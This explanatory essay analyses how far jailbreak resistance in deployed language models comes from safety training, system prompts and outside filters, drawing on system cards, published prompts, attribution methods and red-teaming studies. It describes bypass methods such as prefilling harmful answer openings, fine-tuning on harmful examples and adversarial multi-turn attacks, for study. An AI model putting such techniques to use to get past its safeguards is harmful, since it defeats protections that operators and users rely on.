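# How much of an AI model's resistance to jailbreaks comes from the model, and how much from its system prompt

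## What a refusal depends on in a deployed model

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Companies that offer such a model as a chat assistant also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or malicious software. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse. Refusal robustness is how reliably the model keeps refusing harmful requests when someone tries to jailbreak it.

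A deployed model's resistance to jailbreaks comes partly from its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and partly from its system prompt, a text that the service's operator places before each conversation and that the model has learned to prioritize. A person using a chat app encounters both together and cannot tell from a refusal which of them produced it. How much does each contribute, and how much resistance remains when the same weights are run without the system prompt?

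### One request on its way through

Suppose a user opens a chat app and asks for working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Part of a model's response to a request is determined months earlier, in pretraining, when the company trains the network to predict text in a large collection of documents it has chosen. Most of the information the model can give about programming, including malicious programming, comes from those documents. For Claude Fable 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, the collection consisted of public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to the accompanying test report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also filtered the data. If a company filtered out enough of the writing on a dangerous subject, the model could give little information about it.

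Next, in safety training, the company trains the pretrained network further to behave as an assistant and, among other things, to decline harmful requests. The tendency to refuse requests for ransomware is then stored in the weights, so every copy of the weights includes it.

A refusal can depend on the chat format. A model reads one continuous run of text, so the software around it has to mark which parts came from the operator and the user, and where the model's own turn begins. The model learned to act as an assistant on text laid out this way, so someone who can change the layout may be able to present the same request in a form that the safety training covered less well.

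The system prompt comes before the user's message. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe its instructions as applying throughout the conversation and overriding anything that conflicts with them. The model learns this priority in training rather than having it programmed in, so it can fail by accident or because a user deliberately works to break it. In one test, Mu and colleagues added between one and twenty simple if-then rules to the prompt of a text adventure game. Even with no hostile user and no conflicting instructions, the success rate of the models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. Real prompts from two public stores of custom assistants contained 5.1 such rules on average. An instruction against writing malicious code therefore works only as well as the model has been trained to follow instructions of that kind.

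Finally, the company can run filters outside the model. Anthropic's filter for cyberattacks has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then checks that traffic, and its result and the probe's together determine whether to block the conversation. The probe counts as an outside filter, even though it reads the model's internal activity, because Anthropic can switch it off without changing the model's weights. When the filter catches the ransomware request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead of Fable 5.1 on most of Anthropic's interfaces.

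### Who controls which layer

When a model's maker runs its own consumer app, the maker controls everything. Many businesses instead use the same model through an API, which lets a developer's software send text to the model and receive text back. The developer is then the operator and writes the system prompt or leaves it empty. Some companies also publish their models' weights for download, and whoever runs one of those models decides nearly everything.

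| Layer | Maker's own consumer app | API | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The maker | The maker | The maker, before release |
| Safety training | The maker | The maker | The maker, until someone retrains the weights |
| Chat format | The maker | Mostly the maker | Whoever runs the model |
| System prompt | The maker | The developer | Whoever runs the model |
| Outside filters | The maker | The maker, plus any that the developer adds | Whoever runs the model, if they want any |

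The API column causes the most confusion because even when a developer sends no system prompt, the response doesn't depend on the weights alone. The maker's filters stay on, and they can behave differently in the API than in the app. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when a prompt to Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, was flagged, the app sent it to Opus 4.8, but the API refused it unless the developer had switched on a fallback. The difference persists in the successor from November 2026. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that most of the company's apps reroute flagged questions automatically (cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, biology to Opus 5), while API customers must configure this themselves.

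Filters can also change while the model stays the same. In August 2026 Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology filter, which cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Someone who asked the same borderline biology question in July and again in late August could have had it answered by the weaker model the first time and by Fable 5 the second.

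### Two things people call the "base model"

Researchers usually use "base model" to mean a network that has been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant. In discussions of products, the phrase often means the finished assistant without its system prompt. A base model in the first sense has had no safety training, so comparing it with a chat app measures the combined effect of safety training and the system prompt, which writers may then wrongly attribute to just one of them.

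From here on, *pretrained model* means a model trained only to predict text, and *bare model* means the finished, safety-trained model run with no system prompt and no outside filters. A third kind, which Anthropic calls a "helpful-only" model, is an assistant without any safeguards. Anthropic uses it in testing, for example to play the attacker.

API customers don't use the bare model, because filters are also running. For its tests of harmful requests, Anthropic switched off the additional production safeguards and ran Fable 5.1 both on the API with no system prompt and with a nearly final version of the system prompt from its consumer apps. The results labeled "API, without a system prompt" are therefore for the bare model.

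A product name does not reliably show whether a model was tested with a system prompt, so readers have to check the configuration each time. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, and Mythos is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. Its chapter on harmful requests sometimes uses "Mythos 5.1" for the model without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" for the model with one, but the tables of results put both under "Fable 5.1".

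### Counting refusals

Three rates recur in research on jailbreaks. In an invented example, a tester has 200 harmful requests and 100 acceptable requests on sensitive topics. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model's answer doesn't facilitate the harm. If the tester sends the harmful requests unaltered and 10 answers help with the harm, this rate is 190 out of 200, or 95%. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. If the tester rewrites the same 200 requests with a jailbreak and 60 get a harmful answer, this rate is 30%. The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the model declines. If it declines 2 of the 100, this rate is 2%.

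The 95% and 30% figures come from the same model and the same requests, so a success rate means little unless the tester also names the attack. Over-refusal is measured as a check on the other two metrics, because a program that refused every message would have a perfect harmless response rate but be useless.

Anthropic's version of the test, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, counts an answer as harmless even without a refusal if it steers the user somewhere safe. An answer that includes a refusal can also still be flagged as harmful. In one case, the bare Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. A tester who only searched for words of refusal would have passed many answers like this, but Anthropic grades strictly and flagged them for their procedural detail, including some that discouraged drug use.

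These are also plain requests, sent once, with little effort to get past a refusal, so good behaviour on them is only weak evidence that a model would resist a jailbreak. Anthropic's longer conversations come closer to testing that resistance. In them, a second model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful, and Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Each risk area has its own marking scheme, so scores for child safety and violent extremism are not comparable.

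In this report, "attack success rate" refers only to harmful answers. In work on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else, it is how often the model carries out the planted task. Mu and colleagues use the term that way.

### Refusing and being unable

Refusal robustness concerns help that a model could give but withholds. A model that cannot write ransomware could have an excellent harmless response rate on that subject even if it never refuses a request. Testers therefore need independent evidence of what the model can do, and the obvious way to get it is to test the model without its safeguards. For cybersecurity, Anthropic measures the skills of Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards disabled.

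Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, with its filters on, performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 4.8 ends up doing them. A user who gets a mediocre answer on one of these tasks has not been refused, and the answer does not show the limits of Fable 5.1's knowledge. An outright block is easier to recognise, at least for developers, because the API marks a safeguard refusal with its own code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists this code among the things a developer may need to handle.

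### What is in a real system prompt

Anthropic publishes the system prompt of its consumer apps. The version on its documentation page *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is several thousand words long, and much of it has nothing to do with harm. The page's headings are in German, but the prompt is in English. The prompt opens with product information, such as which Claude models exist, which apps offer them and where to send a customer with a billing question. Later rules cover tone, bullet points, political even-handedness and how to talk about events after the model's training data ends.

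The refusal section comes right after the product information and begins with child safety. Anthropic forbids romantic or sexual content involving minors, and anything that helps an adult groom a child or isolate a child from trusted adults. Several of the rules deal with manipulation more than with content. If the model notices that it is mentally rewording a request to make it acceptable, it should treat that as a reason to refuse. After refusing on child-safety grounds, it should treat the rest of the conversation with extreme caution. It should also give the principle behind a refusal without revealing which cues triggered it, since describing where the line is teaches people how to get around it.

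Anthropic instructs the model to decline technical details about weapons however the user frames the request, and not to justify helping on the ground that the information is public. For illegal drugs, the model may describe overdose signs and dangerous interactions but may not give dosing or production advice. Anthropic rules out malicious code even for education, and lets the model explain that the app does not permit such work even for legitimate purposes. An explicit instruction therefore covers our ransomware request in the app, in addition to whatever the model's training would have led it to do. The copyright instructions are far longer than those on weapons, drugs and malicious code combined. A separate section on wellbeing covers self-harm and eating disorders. Another tells the model that Anthropic may insert reminders when a classifier fires, so a filter can also act by adding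 instructions to the conversation.

Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published system prompts and found that the paragraph on drugs was new in Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had a lower harmless response rate than Claude Opus 5, the release before it, and illegal drugs account for most of the gap. Anthropic seems to have measured this weakness in the model and added the paragraph to compensate, although the company does not connect the two. It was more explicit when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, writing that updates to the app's system prompt had largely dealt with several problems, some of them in child safety, and that it was working on fixing them in training for later models.

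According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index to these pages, the published version serves some chats with web search turned off, and other chats run on versions the company does not publish. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule that was missing from the published prompt, and the model described further blocks of instructions that follow the core text, depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own input deserves some caution, but this one fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions. An outside researcher who gives the bare model the published prompt is therefore not testing the same setup as the app.

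### The developer without the prompt

Anthropic's updates to the consumer app's system prompt do not apply to the API. A developer building a homework helper on Fable 5.1 might write a five-line prompt telling the model to be friendly and stick to algebra. That product has the same weights as the app but none of the app's instructions about drugs, grooming or self-harm. Anthropic's filters still apply, but the ones it advertises for the Fable models guard mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. For much of the protection against other kinds of harm, the developer relies heavily on the model's safety training.

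Anthropic's testers found that in some long conversations about child safety, the model accepted an academic or protective framing and became specific about grooming tactics. Anthropic judged that this would not meaningfully help an offender, because protective literature already contains as much detail. But the lapses occurred mostly in the model without the consumer app's system prompt, and Anthropic advises API developers to add their own safeguards to the system prompt. The harmless response rate for single requests was also lower without the app's prompt, at 94.67% compared with 99.53% with it. A developer who finds the consumer app hard to jailbreak and then builds on the API has therefore tested a different system from the one customers will use.

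## What it means to credit robustness to the model or to its instructions

A system prompt's contribution to a product's resistance to jailbreaks is how much worse the same model does against the same attacks without the prompt. The contribution of safety training is likewise measured by comparison with a model that never had it. Each comparison is simple on its own, but the two contributions need not add up to the product's total resistance.

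### Model, attack and context

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, write attack success rate as ASR(m, a, s), where m is the model, a is the attack, and s is the state that earlier context has put the model in. That context could include a long conversation, but they vary only the system prompt, so s can stand for the system prompt here. Older jailbreak research mostly reported ASR(m, a), with s fixed at some default. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, list the system prompt among a system's configuration settings, and drop the configuration from their notation when they consider only one. Leaving it out is harmless within a single experiment, but can mislead a reader who compares two published rates without noticing that the defaults differed.

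Comparing small and large models changes m. Comparing one network before and after safety training also changes m, so m includes size, pretraining data and safety training. Deleting or rewriting a system prompt changes s, and trying a new jailbreak changes a. Comparing two companies' chat apps changes both m and s, along with the outside filters, which the notation leaves out. We therefore can't tell from the gap between the apps which of these caused it.

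Even keeping the attack (a) the same is ambiguous. Park and colleagues used fixed attacks, preparing each one against the model in its default state and then sending the identical text under every system prompt. An adaptive attacker would rework the text to suit each system prompt (s), so a would change along with s. The two methods can give different results for the same system prompt. A prompt might do well against the fixed text only because the attacker tuned the wording to a model without that prompt.

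The measured effect of removing a system prompt or safety training can depend on what replaces it. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause minus the level with a specified alternative, with everything else held constant. For a system prompt, the alternative might be an empty prompt, one bland line, or the same prompt without its safety instructions, and each could produce a different estimate. For safety training, it might be a pretrained model or one trained only to be helpful.

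### Four combinations, two orders

The following numbers are invented. A tester runs the same attack, with the same set of harmful requests, against two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without. Each version is tested with and without safety instructions. The version without safety training is a helpful-only model, so it still follows instructions.

| Invented attack success rates | No safety instructions | Safety instructions |
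|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 80% | 50% |
| Safety training | 20% | 2% |

A two-by-two design tests a model with and without safety training, and with and without system prompt instructions. Training and instructions together reduce attack success from 80% to 2%, and the question is how many of those 78 percentage points to credit to the instructions.

Suppose the tester adds the instructions first. Attack success falls from 80% to 50%, so the instructions get credit for 30 percentage points. Training then lowers it to 2%, so training gets credit for the other 48. If training comes first, it lowers attack success from 80% to 20% and gets credit for 60 points, which leaves 18 for the instructions. The finished product is the same in both cases, with the same weights, the same prompt and a 2% attack success rate.

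A common solution is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing a group's joint gains. Each member's share is the average of what it adds over every order in which the members could join. With two members there are two orders, so the instructions get (30 + 18) / 2 = 24 points and training gets (60 + 48) / 2 = 54, which add up to the full 78.

The order matters because the two defences interact, so the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. *Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) gives the standard epidemiological measure of interaction between two causes, which is the rate with both causes, minus the rate with each alone, plus the rate with neither. Here that is 2 − 20 − 50 + 80 = 12 points. Separately the defences remove 30 and 60 points, 90 in all, but together they remove only 78. One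 natural reading is that some attacks would fail against either defence. The Shapley value splits the 12 points equally, so it credits the defences with 24 points (30 − 6) and 54 points (60 − 6). Splitting the interaction equally always gives the same result as averaging over orders, a classical result that *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) applies to the same problem in climate simulations.

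The average also discards information about how the instructions and the training interact. If the two middle cells of the table were 56% for instructions alone and 26% for training alone, the Shapley values would still be 24 and 54, but there would be no interaction, and deleting the prompt from the finished product would reduce resistance by 24 points instead of 18. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) tests a four-role search agent in all 16 combinations of trained and untrained roles, and likewise points out that the Shapley value reduces each role's contribution to one number, which doesn't show which roles depend on each other.

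Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, proposes reporting the whole range of credit each cause could receive, which is its separate effect plus anywhere from none to all of the causes' joint effect. In the original example, the instructions get between 18 and 30 points and training gets between 48 and 60. The ranges are wide because the question is vague, so testing more requests would not narrow them. Weitze also rules out some methods, such as the advertising industry's practice of giving all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw. People reason the same way about chat apps when an app refuses to write ransomware and they credit its published prompt, which forbids malicious code, although the bare model might have refused anyway.

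Weitze's framework also covers cases where one cause influences the other, which the table doesn't show. For example, a weakness in Fable 5.1 apparently led Anthropic to add the paragraph on drugs. A company with worse safety training might therefore write a longer prompt, so "the same product without the training" could mean an untrained model with either today's prompt or the prompt the company would have written for that model. The two-by-two design uses today's prompt.

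### Points and log-odds

The comparisons so far have used percentage points. Statisticians often prefer odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and take their natural logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. An 80% success rate is odds of 4, or log-odds of 1.39. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, −1.39 at 20% and −3.89 at 2%.

| Reduction in attack success (invented example) | Percentage points | Log-odds |
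|---|---|---|
| From instructions, without training | 30 | 1.39 |
| From instructions, with training | 18 | 2.51 |
| From training, without instructions | 60 | 2.77 |
| From training, with instructions | 48 | 3.89 |

Once the model has had safety training, the instructions have a smaller effect in percentage points but a larger one in log-odds. Both columns are calculated correctly from the same four rates.

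Part of the explanation is that percentages stop at zero. After safety training, only 20% of attacks succeed, so no prompt could lower the rate by another 30 points. If the separate effects added up in percentage points, attack success with both defences would be −10%. Log-odds have no floor, and if the effects added up on that scale, about 6% of attacks would succeed. The actual figure is 2%, so the two defences work better together than you would expect from their separate effects.

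Percentage points are the right unit for counting harm. If an operator faces 10,000 such attacks a day, deleting the instructions would add 1,800 harmful answers a day with the trained model and 3,000 with the untrained one. Medical researchers also prefer points when they decide where to spend on prevention, according to *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors*.

For a single determined attacker, proportional changes matter more than changes in percentage points. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the instructions would raise the average number of attempts needed from 5 to 50 on the trained model, but only from 1.25 to 2 on the untrained one. When success is rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so changes in log-odds roughly track proportional changes in the number of attempts. Proportions may also fit the way the two defences work.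 *Annual Research Review*, on developmental disorders in children, argues that a multiplicative scale suits causes that act in successive stages, with later ones working on whatever the earlier ones left. If a prompt stopped a steady fraction of the attacks that got past the training, its effect would be constant as a proportion but would shrink in percentage points as the training stopped more attacks.

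Log-odds, however, magnify small differences near zero. If the last cell were 1% instead of 2%, the instructions' effect on the trained model would rise from 18 to 19 percentage points, but from 2.51 to 3.21 in log-odds. With 100 test requests, a single different answer would produce that change.

The claim that a prompt and a model's training "don't interact" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

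### Whether there has to be a share

Perhaps it is a mistake to try to divide robustness into a share from the model and a share from its instructions. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 essay on genes and environment, compares two pairs of workers building a wall. If both workers lay bricks, we can measure each one's contribution by counting the bricks they laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell how much of the wall each built by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

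Safety instructions seem to depend heavily on training, because training teaches a model to give its system prompt priority. Suppose, in a second invented case, that the untrained version is a pretrained model that ignores the instructions completely. Attack success on it is 80% with or without them, while on the trained model it is still 20% without them and 2% with them. The instructions now get credit for 0 points if they are added before training and 18 points if they are added after. Their Shapley value is the average, 9 points, which matches no experiment anyone could run on these models, since deleting the prompt raises attack success by 18 points on the trained model and by 0 on the untrained one. The 24 points in the original example don't match any possible experiment either.

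Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by dividing up the variation between scores. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does this for medical tasks, splitting the variation between the model, the harness (the software that turns a model into an agent), the interaction between them and repeated runs. It discloses that its "harness share" includes the whole interaction, which is a choice about credit. On the original invented table, this method attributes 83% of the variation to training, 16% to instructions and 1% to the interaction. The Shapley value gave the instructions 31% of the reduction when measured in points, and would give them 37% in log-odds. The instructions' share of the variation is lower mainly because the method squares the effects, which increases the larger effect's share.

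Lewontin's objection to such figures is that they depend on which cases are in the sample. If ten models had all received equally thorough safety training, training would explain none of the variation between them, even if all ten would fail without it. An overall figure can also hide a large effect on a particular model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the choice of scaffold (another name for this kind of software) explained about 0.5% of the overall variance in safety scores, yet it shifted a DeepSeek model's score on one test by as much as 47.5 points.

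In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) suggest giving up degrees of causation for single events. In their example, one author has the idea for a paper, another puts in the most hours and a third writes most of the words. Each of these facts is useful for something, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the revisions. They suggest using the facts directly, because a further figure for "how much each caused the paper" would add nothing. They accept that one thing may be a stronger cause than another across a population, so their argument counts most against asking whether the prompt or the training produced one particular refusal, and less against comparing rates over hundreds of requests.

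Northcott gives the best reply to the sceptics, arguing that a cause's strength can be measured even when causes interact, as long as the other causes are held fixed. Northcott illustrates this with made-up probabilities for the Nazi rise to power. Mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together make a Nazi government 80% likely, and any one of them alone makes it 5% likely. Removing just one of the three lowers the probability by 70, 60 or 50 points, depending on which is removed. These strengths add up to far more than 80, which Northcott accepts because each measures the effect of removing a different cause. This also resolves the worry about order, because a cause can have one strength when the others are present and another when they are absent.

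By this method, adding the instructions in the mortar case to the trained model gives a reduction of 18 points, and adding the training to a product that already has the instructions gives a reduction of 78. These add up to 96 points, but the total reduction is only 78. Northcott therefore succeeds in defending the measurement of each part's effect, but not the division of a fixed total between them, and on that narrower point Lewontin seems to be right. Calculating shares requires a rule for dividing the interaction, and the four rates don't provide one.

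### Losing the prompt, or changing the model under it

Removing a product's system prompt raises the attack success rate by ASR(m, a, no prompt) − ASR(m, a, s), which is 20 − 2 = 18 points in the original example. This difference matters to a developer who moves from a model maker's consumer app to its API. It doesn't depend on the order in which training and the system prompt are added, because the model is already trained.

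A developer who has tested a prompt and then switches to a cheaper or newer model needs a different subtraction, ASR(m′, a, s) − ASR(m, a, s), where m′ is the replacement. If the replacement were the untrained version in the example, the attack success rate would rise by 50 − 2 = 48 points. The prompt's 18-point effect also doesn't carry over to the new model. The same prompt lowers the untrained version's rate by 30 points, and Park and colleagues found that the same role description could affect different real models very differently.

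Both answers are definite once the tester has specified the attack, whether it adapts, and what replaces the missing part. Weitze advises basing decisions on effects like these wherever possible and reserving attribution for explaining a system to other people. The two subtractions require three test runs in total. A fourth run, of the new model without the prompt, shows how much the prompt still adds to the new model's robustness.

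## Refusal before and after safety training

The obvious comparison for a safety-trained model is the pretrained model it was built from. Pretrained models refuse harmful requests quite often, so some of a finished model's refusals may not come from its safety training or its instructions.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) sent 100 harmful requests to three pretrained models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to the chat models built on them. (The number before each B is the model's size in billions of weights.) They gave the pretrained models no system prompt but formatted each request as a conversation. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the pretrained models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

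A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, and a refusal is a plausible continuation of a harmful request to an "assistant". One commenter on the post thought the same model would predict far fewer scruples if the request were addressed to a "henchman".

It is less clear that these models had learned only from ordinary web text. Other commenters pointed out that Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining data, and that Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's. LLaMA 1 is a clearer test because its web data predate ChatGPT's release. It also refused about half of the requests, but its responses were short and blunt, and some merely said that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. Kissane and colleagues call these "incompetent refusals". A commenter tried Pythia 12B, another model with known pretraining data, and it refused only 13%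 of the time. When given a two-sentence introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused every harmful request, although the introduction didn't mention harm. Many of those refusals were also incompetent, so they are poor evidence that the model's refusals are robust.

The 48% also depends on the layout of the conversation and on counting stock phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, had another model judge whether answers to 330 harmful requests were harmful. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the pretrained Gemma-7B to 85.4%, compared with 0% and 2.1% for their chat versions. Safety training greatly increases refusals, but pretrained models already refuse sometimes.

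### Instructions in place of training

Instructions alone can close nearly all of that gap on plain requests. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave pretrained models a system prompt and a few example conversations, without changing the weights. They adapted the system prompt from the one for Llama 2's chat model, which covers harmlessness and refusing controversial topics. ChatGPT then scored the safety of the answers to 200 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

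Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with only a simple template around the request. Adding example conversations in a plain style raised this only to 1.97. With the system prompt and three examples rewritten in the style of a careful assistant, it scored 4.29, and with eight examples, one of them about safety, it scored 4.97. The chat model scored 5.00, but Lin and colleagues ran the chat models with their developers' recommended system prompts, so that score is for the model and prompt together.

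The examples may matter less than the system prompt. The much larger Llama-2-70B went from 1.50 to 4.88 with the system prompt and a single example, which was about renewable energy. However, Lin and colleagues didn't test the system prompt without examples, and the rewritten answers also had a cautious style that the model could copy.

An, Kim and Kim (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They found that pretrained models learned to reject unsafe requests even when trained only on answers, without the matching requests. They report the same effect from putting examples in the prompt.

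A student on a Harvard AI safety course later tried the comparison on two newer models. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model with little safety-specific training, and RealSafe-R1-8B is a related model with extra safety training. The student wrote a brief safety prompt, a list of eight principles and about thirty lines of rules, then tested every combination of the three, as well as no prompt. Each test included 200 harmful requests and 200 acceptable ones that looked risky.

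Every prompt greatly increased the first model's refusals of harmful requests, and suitable prompts brought it within 5% of RealSafe's rate. It also refused acceptable requests much less often than RealSafe did, about half as often for the hardest ones and a fifth to a tenth as often for the others. However, RealSafe refused 98–100% of the hardest acceptable requests, so the prompts were being compared with rather clumsy safety training. The two models were built on different networks, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, which may account for part of the difference. The student ran each test only three times, found that over-refusal varied widely, and did no significance tests.

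These experiments show that instructions can get a pretrained or lightly trained model to refuse direct requests for something harmful, but none of them involved jailbreaks.

### Four kinds of model under attack

An older experiment had people attack a prompted model, and the prompt failed. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers to get harmful replies out of Anthropic's research models. They compared four kinds of model at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights. Workers didn't know which model they were talking to. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances per turn and also produced training data. The workers made 38,961 attempts, and most conversations lasted one to four turns.

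The researchers used those choices to train a preference model, a separate network that predicts which of two replies people would find less harmful. They used it to build two of the four kinds of model and to score the worst reply in each conversation.

| Model | How it works | Harmlessness score from 2.7B to 52B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A pretrained model with one example conversation in front of it | Flat |
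| Prompted | A pretrained model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Flat, and little different from plain |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies and the preference model keeps the two least harmful | Flat, and the hardest to attack overall |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | The prompted model, trained further to earn high scores from the preference model | Rises with size, and matches rejection sampling at 52B |

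The prompt's failure surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because in earlier tests it had made models much less toxic, especially the 52B one. Those tests used a fixed set of text openings, while the crowdworkers could change their approach after every reply. The researchers suggest that the fixed openings were less adversarial. That might also explain why scores were high in Lin and colleagues' tests, where nobody pushed back after a refusal. But the prompts also differed, since Ganguli and colleagues relied on example conversations, and Lin and colleagues added an explicit description of how the assistant should behave.

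There is some reason to doubt that the RLHF models improved with size. The improvement appears only in the harmlessness score, which those models were trained to maximise, and the larger RLHF models were also trained with larger preference models. The workers also rated their own success after each conversation, and those ratings show no clear trend with size for any kind of model. These ratings are noisy, though. When reviewers rated how successful the attacks had been in 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

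This experiment is the closest early case of the two-by-two design. The plain model has neither defence, the prompted model has only instructions, and the RLHF model has both. The fourth cell, safety training without a prompt, is missing because the RLHF training started from the prompted model. When the prompt is added first and the training second, the prompt accounts for almost none of the added resistance. Measuring the effects in the other order would have required safety training without the prompt, which Ganguli and colleagues didn't do. Rejection sampling doesn't fit the table because it works more like an outside filter that chooses among finished replies.

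### What safety training changes

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one. Safety training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

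Given the same preceding text, a Llama 2 chat model and its pretrained version usually favor the same next token. Lin and colleagues took answers from the chat model and checked how the pretrained version ranked each token. It ranked 77.7% of them first and 92.2% in the top three. The tokens that differed mostly related to style and caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and the differences were largest early in the answer.

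Qi and colleagues found the same pattern for harmful requests. The two models' probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

When the researchers then forced the pretrained models to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, without any change to the weights. Pretraining data contains many refusals, and text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. The same tendency to continue an opening makes chat models vulnerable. When the researchers started the chat models' answers with a long enough opening from a harmful answer, the models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

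Safety training gives a model little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't normally begin with harmful help and then stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training can't penalise what would have followed. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that standard training does little to change the later tokens because a pretrained model already continues a long opening consistently.

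Such shallow training is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 100 harmful examples, and six small updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

Later work suggests that ordinary training tends to take this shortcut, but that other training can avoid it. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, on average across three models. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision. Training then changes the whole assessment, most strongly near the decision, and again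 leaves the later text much the same as before. As a result, an attacker can no longer get past the decision just by supplying the first words of a reply.

The models also seem to recognise harm well after the point in an answer where shallow training stops making them act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and measured the model's internal activity there. This activity clearly distinguished harmful from harmless answers, and the distinction became clearer as the answer got longer. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

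Kissane and colleagues also averaged each model's internal activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the pretrained models' activity made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. For Qwen and Gemma, a direction taken from the chat model also worked in the pretrained one, and removing it almost eliminated refusals. Safety training therefore appears to have strengthened an existing mechanism in those two families. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction didn't stop the pretrained model from refusing, so its chat training may have built a new one.

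*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against generalising from studies like these. The studies cover selected models and settings, and they don't show that safety training changes only style. They do help explain how a prompt can come so close to matching safety training on plain requests, since both can steer the model towards a refusal it could already write.

### A prompt trained into the weights

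A company can also train a model to behave as if it had been given a prompt, using a method called context distillation. The company runs a model with the prompt, then trains a copy to respond in the same way without it. Ganguli and colleagues used this method on their prompted models because the prompt's 14 example conversations took up much of the limited space for input and slowed the model down. In Anthropic's earlier tests, distilled models behaved almost exactly like prompted ones.

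Suppose the operator in the invented example from the previous section distilled the safety instructions perfectly into the trained model. Attack success would then be 2% with no system prompt. Before distillation, deleting the instructions would have reduced resistance by 18 percentage points. Afterwards there would be no instructions to delete, so a researcher running an ablation would attribute all of the protection to the model, even though it came from the same instructions.

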